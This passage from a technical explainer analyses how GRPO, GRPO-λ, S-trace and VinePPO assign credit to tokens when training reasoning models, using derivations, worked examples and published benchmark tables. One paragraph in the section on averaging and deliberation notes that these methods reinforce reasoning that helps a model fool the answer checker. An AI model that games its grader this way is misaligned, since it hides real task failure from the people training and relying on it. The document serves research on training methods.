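Using the prompt's baseline for every token makes the updates noisier after the insight. For those later tokens, the average squared credit is 0.25 with the prompt's baseline and 0.09 with the correct value of 0.9, so the noise in each update has nearly three times the variance. Before the insight, the two baselines are equal, so the noise is the same.

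### Objections to uniform credit

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call uniform credit a fundamental credit assignment failure because one correct step in the middle of a response leads GRPO to reinforce every token around it, including preamble and filler. This is true of a single rollout. But they also prove that a baseline adds no bias, and they conclude that GRPO is exact for a single response with a reward at the end.

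For an agent that takes several turns and collects rewards along the way, Mishra and colleagues derive a bias in the estimated advantage that grows with each turn. It has two parts: the rewards the agent has already received, and the difference between the value of its current state and the value of the prompt. Both are fixed before the agent acts, so they average to zero once the trainer multiplies them by the gradient of the log-probability. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that removing past rewards from an action's credit changes the variance of the update but not its average. The bias in the advantage therefore adds noise to the update, which can be severe, but doesn't bias the update itself.

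Shen and colleagues describe uniform credit as coarse and high in variance, which fits the derivation above. Zhang calls it a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. Length matters because each additional choice adds noise, while the signal from the decisive step stays the same size.

#### Random weights on the tokens

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the difference between noise and bias. The researchers trained models using GRPO with a group size of eight, then repeated the training with each token's advantage multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Because these random weights don't depend on the text, they halve the average update without changing its direction. By the derivation, they should therefore do little harm beyond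 adding noise. The table gives average scores across the paper's mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with random weights | GRPO with weights by influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.7 |

The last column uses the paper's own method, which masks each token and measures how much the model's answer changes. Its gains of about two points suggest that the noise from uniform credit does reduce performance, but only modestly, at least for responses of up to 1,024 tokens. VinePPO and related methods go further and measure how much each part of a response contributed to the reward.

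#### The gradient-rank experiment

Mishra and colleagues also argue that uniform credit confines the update to very few directions. They trained Nemotron-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight responses and three random seeds. Every 50 steps, they stacked the gradients from each response in selected layers into a matrix and computed its effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the matrix's magnitude. The effective rank was about 2 for every group size, although it could have reached 7 for groups of eight. The strongest direction accounted for between 50% and 80% of the squared magnitude.

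The experiment does not show that uniform credit causes the low rank, because it has no comparison run with separate advantages for each token. Responses to the same school problem share much of their wording, so their gradients may be similar under any credit rule. The update also adds the group's gradients into a single vector, whatever the rank of the matrix, and larger groups still learned faster. Even with a comparison run, one small model on one easy dataset would be weak evidence. The experiment also did not test the suggestion that GRPO teaches templates more than composable reasoning steps.

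### What does change the average update

GRPO differs from the simple estimator in four ways, only two of which can change the relative credit of tokens within a prompt.

#### A response's own reward in the mean

The group mean includes the reward of the response it judges, so it is not fixed in advance. The unbiased alternative is the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$, the average reward of the other responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two differ only by a constant:

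$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

For a correct response in the group of four, the other three rewards average 1/3, so the unbiased advantage is 2/3. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO computes 0.5, which is 0.75 times that. For a group of sixteen, the factor is 0.94. The factor is the same for every token and every prompt, so a higher learning rate can cancel it.

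#### Division by the standard deviation

When rewards are 0 or 1, a group of $G$ responses with $k$ correct has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts, but not how credit is shared among the tokens in that prompt's responses.

To see this, let $h_1$ be the average advantage of a correct response over all the groups in which it might appear, and $h_0$ the average for a wrong one. A token after which the model succeeds with probability $Q$ then gets average credit of

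$$Q h_1 + (1-Q) h_0 = h_0 + (h_1 - h_0)\, Q$$

The term $h_0$ is the same for every word the model could have written there, so it cancels like a baseline. The remaining term is the true advantage multiplied by $h_1 - h_0$, which depends only on the group size and the prompt's success rate. For groups of four and a success rate of 0.5, this factor is about 1.6, which raises the insight's average push from 0.2 to 0.32 and leaves the remark's at zero.

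With groups of sixteen, the factor is about 1.9 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 2.8 for one it solves 10% of the time, so training favors improvement on the harder prompt. Very easy prompts get the same boost. According to Bay and Yearick, as groups grow, the factor approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate of $p$, and training in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$.

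Bay and Yearick prove that the whole group's update equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong responses. That multiplier is 0.33 when seven of eight responses are correct and 0.5 when the group is evenly split. Without the division by the standard deviation, the multipliers would be 0.11 and 0.25, so the division narrows the gap but still leaves the evenly split group with the larger multiplier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, warns that the division makes the formula respond most strongly to prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. This is true of the lone failure in the 7–1 group, which gets an advantage of −2.65, while no response in an evenly split group exceeds 1 in size. But the seven correct responses get only +0.38 each.

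When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, its rewards have a standard deviation of zero and the model learns nothing from it. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen for 44% of problems with eight responses each, based on an 8-billion-parameter model's measured solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more.

Whether the extra weight on hard prompts is good depends on the goal. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable number, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the version without division. The simulation used no language model, and in a real model the prompts share parameters.

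#### Clipping

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, so it had no effect in DeepSeekMath, which made only one update per batch of samples. For DeepSeek-R1, each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, which the trainer split into 16 batches. By the second batch, the policy had changed from the one that generated the responses, so clipping could take effect.

Clipping then affects correct and wrong responses differently. Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a useless token has become 1.3 times as likely as when the model wrote it. In correct responses, the token's term is now constant, so it has no gradient, but in wrong responses it still pushes the probability down. The average push is therefore negative. If the token had become 0.7 times as likely, the average push would be positive. Clipping thus pulls a useless token back toward its old probability, and it limits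 how far a single round of training can raise the probability of a useful one.

DeepSeek's researchers set $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. With PPO's clip function as written, this limits the probability ratio to at most 11, while the lower limit of −9 has no effect because the ratio can't be negative. They report that lower values of $\epsilon$ cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values can make training unstable.

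#### Averaging over the length of a response

The factor $1/|o_i|$ in GRPO's objective divides a response's credit among its tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias toward longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same factor favors short ones.

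Only this departure can credit useless deliberation on average. Suppose the model has written 999 tokens and is equally likely to finish with the next one or to go on for another 1,000 tokens of reconsidering that doesn't change its chances of success. The table uses a baseline of 0.5 and leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Situation | Chance of success | Average credit per token if it stops | Average credit per token if it goes on | Average push toward going on |
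|---|---|---|---|---|
| insight missed | 0.1 | −0.0004 | −0.0002 | +0.00005 |
| insight found | 0.9 | +0.0004 | +0.0002 | −0.00005 |

Without the length average, both choices would get a credit of −0.4 in the first row and +0.4 in the second, so neither would be favored. With it, the model learns to keep writing when it is probably wrong and to stop when it is probably right. The insight's average push in a 1,000-token response is 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.0002. The push in each row is a quarter of that, and using more rollouts doesn't remove it.

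Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones. It attributes the extra length to disproportionately long wrong answers, though other researchers have read the extra length as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which studies training on only correct or only wrong samples, finds the same performance trends with and without the length bias. The bias may therefore affect response length more than accuracy.

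*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a fix called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the response's own length. DAPO, as given in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), divides by the total number of tokens in the group. That total still includes the response's own length, but the effect is smaller. In a group of sixteen responses of 1,000 tokens each, adding 1,000 tokens to one response lowers its credit per token by about 6%, compared with 50% under the original rule.

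Changing the normalization also changes the size of the update. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dropping the standard deviation shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 when one response in eight is correct, while dropping the length average makes the loss thousands of times larger. Anyone who switches must therefore choose a new scale. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses the original formula, averaging over length and dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found the length bias in several popular open-source implementations of PPO.

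### Longer reasoning and more self-checking in DeepSeek's training

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models with GRPO, both from the same base model. DeepSeek-R1 first learned to imitate thousands of selected reasoning examples that included reflection and checking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started GRPO without having seen any worked examples chosen by DeepSeek's staff, so it shows more clearly how the credit rule affects deliberation.

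R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. A response earned an accuracy reward, such as 1 or 0 on a mathematics problem, and a format reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. The format reward therefore depended on whether a reasoning passage was present, regardless of what it contained. The passage's content affected the accuracy reward only through the final answer.

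During training, the share of AIME 2024 problems that R1-Zero solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average response grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative solutions. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reflections. At step 8,200, the researchers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

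Three explanations of the growing length fit these facts. First, longer reasoning may have raised the chance of a correct answer, so the gradient reinforced it. The rise in accuracy supports this, and so does the jump when the limit went up, though the higher limit also allowed long answers that would previously have been cut off. Second, the length average may also have contributed, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests. But the objective in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probabilities of whole responses and has no length average, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*, so it is uncertain whether this bias affected R1-Zero. Third, nothing discouraged long responses. With $\gamma = 1$, extra tokens don't reduce the return, and GRPO keeps the penalty for drifting from the reference model out of the reward. PPO subtracts that penalty from the reward at each token, which DeepSeek's researchers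 think may discourage long responses.

DeepSeek did not train R1-Zero with any of these factors removed, so the contribution of each is unknown. It did report that the models sometimes reasoned excessively about simple questions.

DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, but came close with $\lambda = 1$. This is what we would expect if an inaccurate critic biased the update at $\lambda = 0.95$.

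### What averaging promises about deliberation

The derivation above shows that the average update strengthens each choice in proportion to how much it raises the expected reward, provided that the policy in training wrote the text, every token gets credit from the whole reward, and that credit isn't divided by length. On average, then, a comment on grading that doesn't affect the expected reward isn't reinforced, even if it appears in every successful response. Nor is a comment that appears mostly on easy problems, because the alternatives earn the same credit on those problems. A critic that wrongly assigned a higher value to text containing the comment would have reinforced it.

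The promise applies only on average. Suppose the model makes the remark in half its responses. Each response then pushes the score of that choice up or down by 0.25 at random, while it pushes the score of the insight up by 0.2 on average. If the probabilities stayed fixed, the pushes would add up as follows.

| Responses | Sum of pushes on the insight | Typical size of the sum on the remark |
|---|---|---|
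| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 512 | 102 | 5.7 |

The insight's total grows in proportion to the number of responses. The remark's total grows more slowly, with the square root of that number, and its sign is random. A habit that drifts toward never appearing may stay there, because the model no longer samples it and so gets no update that would bring it back.

Training doesn't remove a habit that the base model already had if it pushes the habit neither up nor down. Removing it takes a penalty on length, a reward that penalizes the habit, or luck.

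Useless deliberation can also become more common without receiving any credit itself. The derivation treats each text separately, but one network produces them all. If checking the answer helps on hard problems, the updates there will probably make checking more common on easy ones too, where it doesn't help and, with $\gamma = 1$, does not lower the return. DeepSeek's reports of excessive reasoning on simple questions fit this explanation, though a length bias would produce much the same behavior.

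Like GAE, GRPO credits reasoning that helps the model fool the checker. If a comment on grading raised the chance of reward from 0.5 to 0.9 by helping to fool the checker, it would receive the same average push as the key insight, and more rollouts would only make that push more reliable. If the model reasons about the checker but then solves the problem honestly, that reasoning receives no push on average, provided the model would have done equally well without it.

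The cancellation for useless tokens also depends on the model sampling each token with the same probabilities that the update adjusts. If the trainer samples responses under one prompt and updates the model under another, the updates to a useless token may not cancel, and uniform credit can systematically make it more likely.

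## Eligibility traces without a critic: GRPO-λ and S-trace

An eligibility trace carries TD errors back to earlier steps, but GRPO has no critic and therefore no TD errors. GRPO-λ, introduced by Parthasarathi and colleagues in October 2025, adds a trace to GRPO by using the group advantage in place of every TD error. The tokens of a response then get different amounts of credit, but the differences depend on each token's position rather than on what it contributed.

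### GAE, grouped by TD error

Write $\xi$ for $\gamma\lambda$ and $g_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. For a response of three tokens, the GAE update is

$$(\delta_1 + \xi\delta_2 + \xi^2\delta_3)\, g_1 + (\delta_2 + \xi\delta_3)\, g_2 + \delta_3\, g_3$$

The same sum, grouped by TD error instead of by token, is

$$\delta_1\, g_1 + \delta_2\,(g_2 + \xi g_1) + \delta_3\,(g_3 + \xi g_2 + \xi^2 g_1)$$

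Each bracket is an eligibility trace. Parthasarathi and colleagues prove that the identity holds exactly for responses of any length, but it still requires a critic to supply $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$.

GRPO-λ then sets every TD error equal to the response's group advantage $\hat{A}$. The three-token update becomes

$$\hat{A}\,\left[(1 + \xi + \xi^2)\, g_1 + (1 + \xi)\, g_2 + g_3\right]$$

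and in a response of $T$ tokens the weight on token $j$ is

$$w_j = \sum_{t=j}^{T} \xi^{t-j} = \frac{1 - \xi^{T-j+1}}{1 - \xi}$$

With $\xi = 0.99$ and 1,000 tokens, the first token has a weight of 100 and the last a weight of 1.

Parthasarathi and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that multiplies the $j$th token's loss directly by $1 + \xi + \dots + \xi^{j-1} = (1 - \xi^j)/(1 - \xi)$. This weight grows from 1 at the first token to 100 at the last. The table compares both versions with GAE under an accurate critic at the same $\lambda$, using the 1,000-token response and a group advantage of 1.

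| Token | What the model writes | GAE, λ = 0.99 | GRPO-λ, trace version | GRPO-λ, weight version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | working | 0.007 | 100 | 1 |
| 120 | remark on grading | 0.024 | 100 | 70 |
| 400 | key insight | 0.40 | 100 | 98 |
| 900 | rest of the solution | 0.037 | 64 | 100 |
| 1,000 | last token | 0.10 | 1 | 100 |

GAE gives the most credit at the insight because the critic's estimate jumps there. The other two columns would be the same if the insight had come at token 50 or not at all.

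A classical trace gives the most credit to the steps just before a TD error. If a critic's value estimate stayed constant during the response, the only TD error would come at the last token, so the tokens near the end would get the most credit. GRPO-λ gives the most credit to the beginning because it places a full-sized error at every token, and the first token receives a share of all 1,000 errors. In the example, the true TD errors sum to 0.5, while GRPO-λ without the division by the standard deviation would put 0.5 at every token, for a total of 500.

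GRPO-λ relies on the outcome at every setting of $\lambda$, so the parameter also no longer balances the critic against the outcome. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain GRPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* distinguishes how far a method carries reward information back from how it measures an action's influence. GRPO-λ changes only the first of these.

#### Two papers, one name, opposite weights

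Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same early-heavy weights in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, the paper on the later method S-trace, and call them the "weight-style" form of GRPO-λ. In Parthasarathi and colleagues' own formula for the weight version, the weights grow with position, so the label refers to opposite weightings in the two papers. The mix-up doesn't affect the later paper's experiments, which use the trace version.

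In the code description in Parthasarathi and colleagues' appendix, the trace's exponent counts back from the last column of a matrix instead of from the current token. Taken literally, this would put the most weight about 100 tokens before the end. It may only be loose notation, since the pseudocode matches the derivation above.

### The case for traces, and its weak step

Parthasarathi and colleagues use a trace because the group mean estimates the value of the prompt and is a less accurate estimate of value at later tokens. They give a lemma that the value of the prompt can exceed the value of a later state by at most the probability that the response would already have ended by then.

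The 1,000-token example breaks this bound. If every response to the prompt has 1,000 tokens, none has ended by token 400, so the bound is zero, but the value falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the model misses the insight. The proof mistakenly treats the average value over all the texts the model might have written as the value of a single text. When the researchers added the bound to the advantage as a correction, it didn't help. The average update didn't need correcting anyway, since a poor baseline only adds noise.

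### What position weights do to the average update

The weight version, like uniform credit, is right on average because the weight at a position doesn't depend on what the model writes there. At token 120 the weight is 70 for every alternative, so the updates from a useless token still cancel on average. The model learns faster from late choices than from early ones, but not in the wrong direction.

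In the trace version, a choice's weight depends on how many tokens come after it, which the choice itself can affect. In the earlier example, the model either stops at 1,000 tokens or goes on for another 1,000 useless ones. The choice has a weight of 1 if the model stops and 100 if it goes on. With the same baseline and length average as before, the average pushes are as follows.

| Situation | Chance of success | Push toward going on, GRPO | Push toward going on, trace version |
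|---|---|---|---|
| insight missed | 0.1 | +0.00005 | −0.005 |
| insight found | 0.9 | −0.00005 | +0.005 |

The trace reverses GRPO's length bias. The model learns to stop when it is probably wrong and to keep writing when it is probably right, even though the extra text is useless. The push toward this behavior is about a quarter of the insight's average push of 0.02, and more rollouts don't remove it. So the trace version can systematically reinforce idle deliberation near the end of a successful response.

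### What GRPO-λ gained

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on each of four sets of mathematics problems, using groups of eight responses, and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives the average scores for the trace version.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
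| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The 4.5-point gain reported in the abstract for the 7B model comes from its best training set. The average gain over all four sets is 2.2 points. Results were sometimes worse than GRPO's, as when the distilled 1.5B model trained on GSM8K and scored 4 to 6 points lower.

On the two 1.5B models, the researchers tried $\lambda = 0.98$ and 0.99 with every combination of the variants. A further variant, "both", was meant to make early tokens count as much as late ones, but by the same calculation as above, it makes the existing tilt steeper. The comparison below averages the published scores over both models and all training sets.

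| Method | Favored tokens | λ = 0.98 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| trace | early | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| weight | late | 30.9 | 35.2 |
| trace, "both" | early, more steeply | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| weight, "both" | late, more steeply | 35.8 | 36.3 |

Parthasarathi and colleagues report that all variants provide significant gains. This fits the training accuracy better than the benchmark results, where two of the eight settings scored below GRPO. The best and worst settings both favor late tokens.

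These runs also differ from GRPO in ways unrelated to position. For GRPO-λ only, the researchers set every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, a right answer then counts ten times as much as a wrong one, so the model mostly learns to imitate its right answers. GRPO-λ also moved the model further from its starting point than GRPO did. Responses were short, limited to 256 tokens for the smaller models and 768 for the largest. The typical difference on AIME 2024 was one or two of its 30 problems.

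### S-trace: credit that survives clipping

Mou and colleagues started from the extra clipping that the trace version causes. It clips the product of the probability ratios of all recent tokens, each raised to a power that shrinks the further back the token is. If every token has become 1% more likely and $\xi = 0.99$, that product approaches 2.7, far above the usual limit of 1.2, even though each token's own ratio is only 1.01. In a correct response, the terms beyond the limit give no gradient. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Mou and colleagues found that GRPO-λ clipped more tokens than GRPO throughout training.

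S-trace (May 2026) clips each step by the current token's own ratio but lets the step's gradient flow back along the trace to earlier tokens. Suppose the insight's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 within a round. Its ratio of 1.4 is over the limit, so GRPO gives it no further credit in a correct response. S-trace still gives it credit from later tokens whose ratios are within the limit. With $\xi = 0.9$, those tokens could contribute up to 9 of the 10 units of weight the insight would have had without clipping.

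Mou and colleagues treat the credit removed by clipping as a lost learning signal. But clipping also limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, and S-trace removes that limit for the tokens whose probabilities have already moved furthest. Mou and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between S-trace's update, before it selects tokens, and that of a plain clipped trace. The bound grows with the change in the policy and with $\xi/(1-\xi)$, which is 9 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 99 at $\lambda = 0.99$. It doesn't show that either update credits the right tokens.

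### Choosing tokens by entropy

S-trace passes later credit back only to the 20% of tokens in a response with the highest entropy. Every token keeps its own direct credit. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) \log \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two.

The idea comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found that half had an entropy below 0.01 and a fifth were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction. Those with the lowest entropy completed words or formulas.

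Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO, using gradients from only the top 20% of tokens in each batch. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

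Training on only the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse, as we would expect, since nearly certain tokens produce very small updates. But that doesn't explain why dropping those tokens helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on only 20% of tokens keeps the model exploring, because overall entropy stayed highest at that fraction.

The cancellation for useless tokens still holds when tokens are selected by entropy, because entropy is computed from the model's whole distribution at a point and is the same whichever token the model then samples. Only the cut-off for the top 20% depends on the rest of the text.

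### S-trace on Qwen3 models

Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They left out the special treatment of negative advantages, which also makes their experiment a cleaner test of GRPO-λ. Their main measure was pass@16, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Here are the averages for the 4B model on five benchmarks, with the weights each method gives before clipping.

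| Method | Weight on each token | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 everywhere | 58.5 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 | 10, falling to 1 over the last few dozen tokens | 60.6 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.99 | 100, falling to 1 over the last few hundred tokens | 63.8 |
| S-trace, random 20% | 10 on selected tokens, 1 on the rest | 61.1 |
| S-trace, top 20% by entropy | 10 on selected tokens, 1 on the rest | 64.7 |

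Choosing tokens at random recovers 2.6 of S-trace's 6.2-point gain, and choosing them by entropy adds the other 3.6. On a long response, GRPO-λ with $\lambda = 0.9$ is close to uniform credit, apart from the final few dozen tokens and the overall scale, so finer credit probably explains little of its advantage here.

The gains were less consistent on the other models. On the 1.7B model, S-trace led GRPO by 1.8 points, but GRPO-λ was about half a point behind GRPO. On the 8B model, S-trace averaged 49.2 on three hard benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for GRPO and 45.3 for GRPO-λ. S-trace won by almost 15 points on AIME 2025 and lost by 11 on AIME 2024, both small tests. Mou and colleagues did not test larger models or tasks outside mathematics.

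S-trace also gave the shortest responses, while Wang and colleagues' selection by entropy gave longer ones. Mou and colleagues suspect that noisy tokens pile up toward the end of a response and that a trace weighted toward early tokens suppresses them indirectly. The length limits may be another reason. Mou and colleagues cut responses off at 2,048 or 3,072 tokens, so a model that reasons at length often fails to reach an answer, while Wang and colleagues allowed 20,480.

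### Opposite weightings and deliberation

At $\lambda = 0.99$, both early-heavy and late-heavy weights beat GRPO on the 1.5B models. If the gain came from strengthening the passages that led to the answer, one of the two should have done worse than uniform credit, unless the useful passages cluster at both ends. More likely causes are the altered negative advantages, larger steps away from the starting model, and chance. The two weightings are also similar over much of a long response. With 1,000 tokens and $\xi = 0.99$, both are above 90 from token 230 to token 771.

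Shen and colleagues describe GRPO-λ as fine-grained credit assignment without a value model, but it distinguishes tokens only by their position. After a success, the trace version strengthens the remark at token 120 about grading exactly as much as the insight, and the weight version strengthens it about 70% as much. Replacing the remark with something useful at the same position would not change the credit.

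Entropy marks the points where the model could have gone another way, including decisions to begin or abandon a line of thought, and the S-trace ablation suggests that this information is useful. In the example, the insight is an even choice and would have been in the top fifth of Wang and colleagues' sample. If the model also makes its remark on grading half the time, the remark's first word is just as uncertain and receives the same tenfold weight. Only the insight changes the chance of success, and to tell the two apart a trainer has to measure that chance before and after each one.

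## VinePPO and other methods that measure what each token contributed

When a response is only text, a trainer can estimate the chance of success at any point by having the model finish the response from there several times. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024; published at ICML 2025) replaces PPO's critic with these estimates. Later methods try to get the same information without the extra sampling, or to extend the idea to agents that use tools.

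### Restarting a response partway through

To estimate the value of a state, VinePPO feeds the text so far back into the current model, samples $K$ continuations and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$th continuation. The advantage is the TD error computed from these estimates, $r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not as training data. The policy samples each continuation from the state being valued, so the estimate is right on average even with $K = 1$. A larger $K$ reduces the noise.

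The idea comes from a variant of TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. That variant needed a simulator that could return to a state in the middle of an episode, which few simulators can do.

Measuring every token would take too much computation, so Kazemnejad and colleagues split each response into reasoning steps and give all the tokens in a step the same advantage. On MATH, a step usually ends at a line break or punctuation mark, and they split steps longer than 100 characters further at points such as equals signs.

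The table applies this to the 1,000-token response, using the paper's default of $K = 9$. It treats the remark on grading and the key insight as separate steps.

| Step | True value before | True value after | Average credit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remark on grading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| key insight | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.19 |
| a later step of the solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.14 |
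| last token | 0.9 | reward of 1 | +0.1 | 0.10 |

The remark gets zero on average and the insight gets 0.4, whether or not this response ends in a correct answer. The method doesn't need a trained critic. Grouping tokens into steps makes the credit slightly less precise, because a remark in the same sentence as the insight would also get 0.4.

The errors in the last column come from sampling. For an idle step at a point with value $p$, the credit has a variance of $2p(1-p)/K$. PPO with an accurate critic and $\lambda = 1$ gives the same step a variance of $p(1-p)$, so VinePPO is less noisy only when $K$ is above 2. At $K = 9$, its variance is about a fifth of PPO's. The earlier tally added up the pushes on a choice the model makes half the time. With $K = 9$, the pushes on the idle remark would typically sum to about 0.5 after 16 responses instead of 1, while those on the insight would still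 sum to 3.2.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps on MATH have an advantage near zero. In one of their examples, the model has to find the vertex of a parabola. The two lines that complete the square get +0.2 and +0.5, and every other line gets 0. In another, the line where the model misreads which quantity should equal 4 gets −0.6, and the lines after it get 0 because the attempt is already bound to fail.

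A third example shows the limits of the estimates. While adding two fractions, the model rewrites 2 × 7 as 14, a step estimated at −0.3, then combines the fractions, a step estimated at +0.4. Both steps are correct and routine. The chance of success may really have changed, but nine continuations could produce swings of this size by luck.

### What VinePPO cost and what it gained

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on MATH and GSM8K. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, then trained it with each method, using 64 responses per question. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three simpler methods for both models on both datasets. Its lead over PPO was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. On the smaller model, accuracy improved when $K$ was raised from 1 to 3 and again from 3 to 9.

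| Model | PPO, time per update | VinePPO, time per update | VinePPO's updates to match PPO's best accuracy | VinePPO's total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, but those for the smaller one don't quite match, since 9 times fewer updates, each taking 4.75 times as long, would make training 1.9 times faster. Updates may have been faster in the early part of the run that this comparison covers. VinePPO also frees the memory that PPO uses for its critic, which is 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

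These savings depend on short responses. Suppose a trainer splits the 1,000-token response into 20 steps and samples nine continuations from the start of each one. If each continuation is as long as the rest of the response, the trainer must generate about 95,000 tokens to score 1,000. A 23,000-token response with steps of the same size would need about 48 million, because the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the response length. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

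The VinePPO paper describes value estimation as the only difference between its PPO and VinePPO runs, but the runs also combine the values differently. VinePPO takes the difference between two neighboring values, while PPO worked best with $\lambda = 1$ in a search from 0.95 to 1. The critic's errors don't bias the policy gradient at $\lambda = 1$, so VinePPO's gain over PPO in these runs came mostly from lower noise, not from removing a bias.

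VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues see this as its main benefit, because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce.

### Testing the critic against repeated sampling

The same restarts can be used to check a critic's accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations at each reasoning step and treated their average reward, which has a typical error of at most 0.03, as the true value. They compared it with the estimates from PPO's critic and from VinePPO.

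An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and reached 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. But an estimate from nine continuations can only be a multiple of one ninth, and the multiples nearest to 0.5 are 0.44 and 0.56, both more than 0.05 away. VinePPO's correct estimates must therefore come mainly from points where the model was almost sure to succeed or fail. At an uncertain point, such as the one before the insight, its estimate is also rough, though unbiased.

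A second test was closer to what credit assignment needs. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave the best one its highest value. For most of training, PPO's critic did little better than chance (20%). VinePPO picked the best step far more often.

The critic's estimates explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the true values, so it had not simply failed to train. A critic can reach that level by recognizing which problems are easy and which attempts have already gone wrong, and still be unable to identify the better of two plausible next sentences. Wang and colleagues later found that a standard critic predicted the direction of a change in value about as well as chance, which fits this explanation.

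The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed. VinePPO's continuations vary less as the text gets longer, because less remains undecided.

### Cheaper signals

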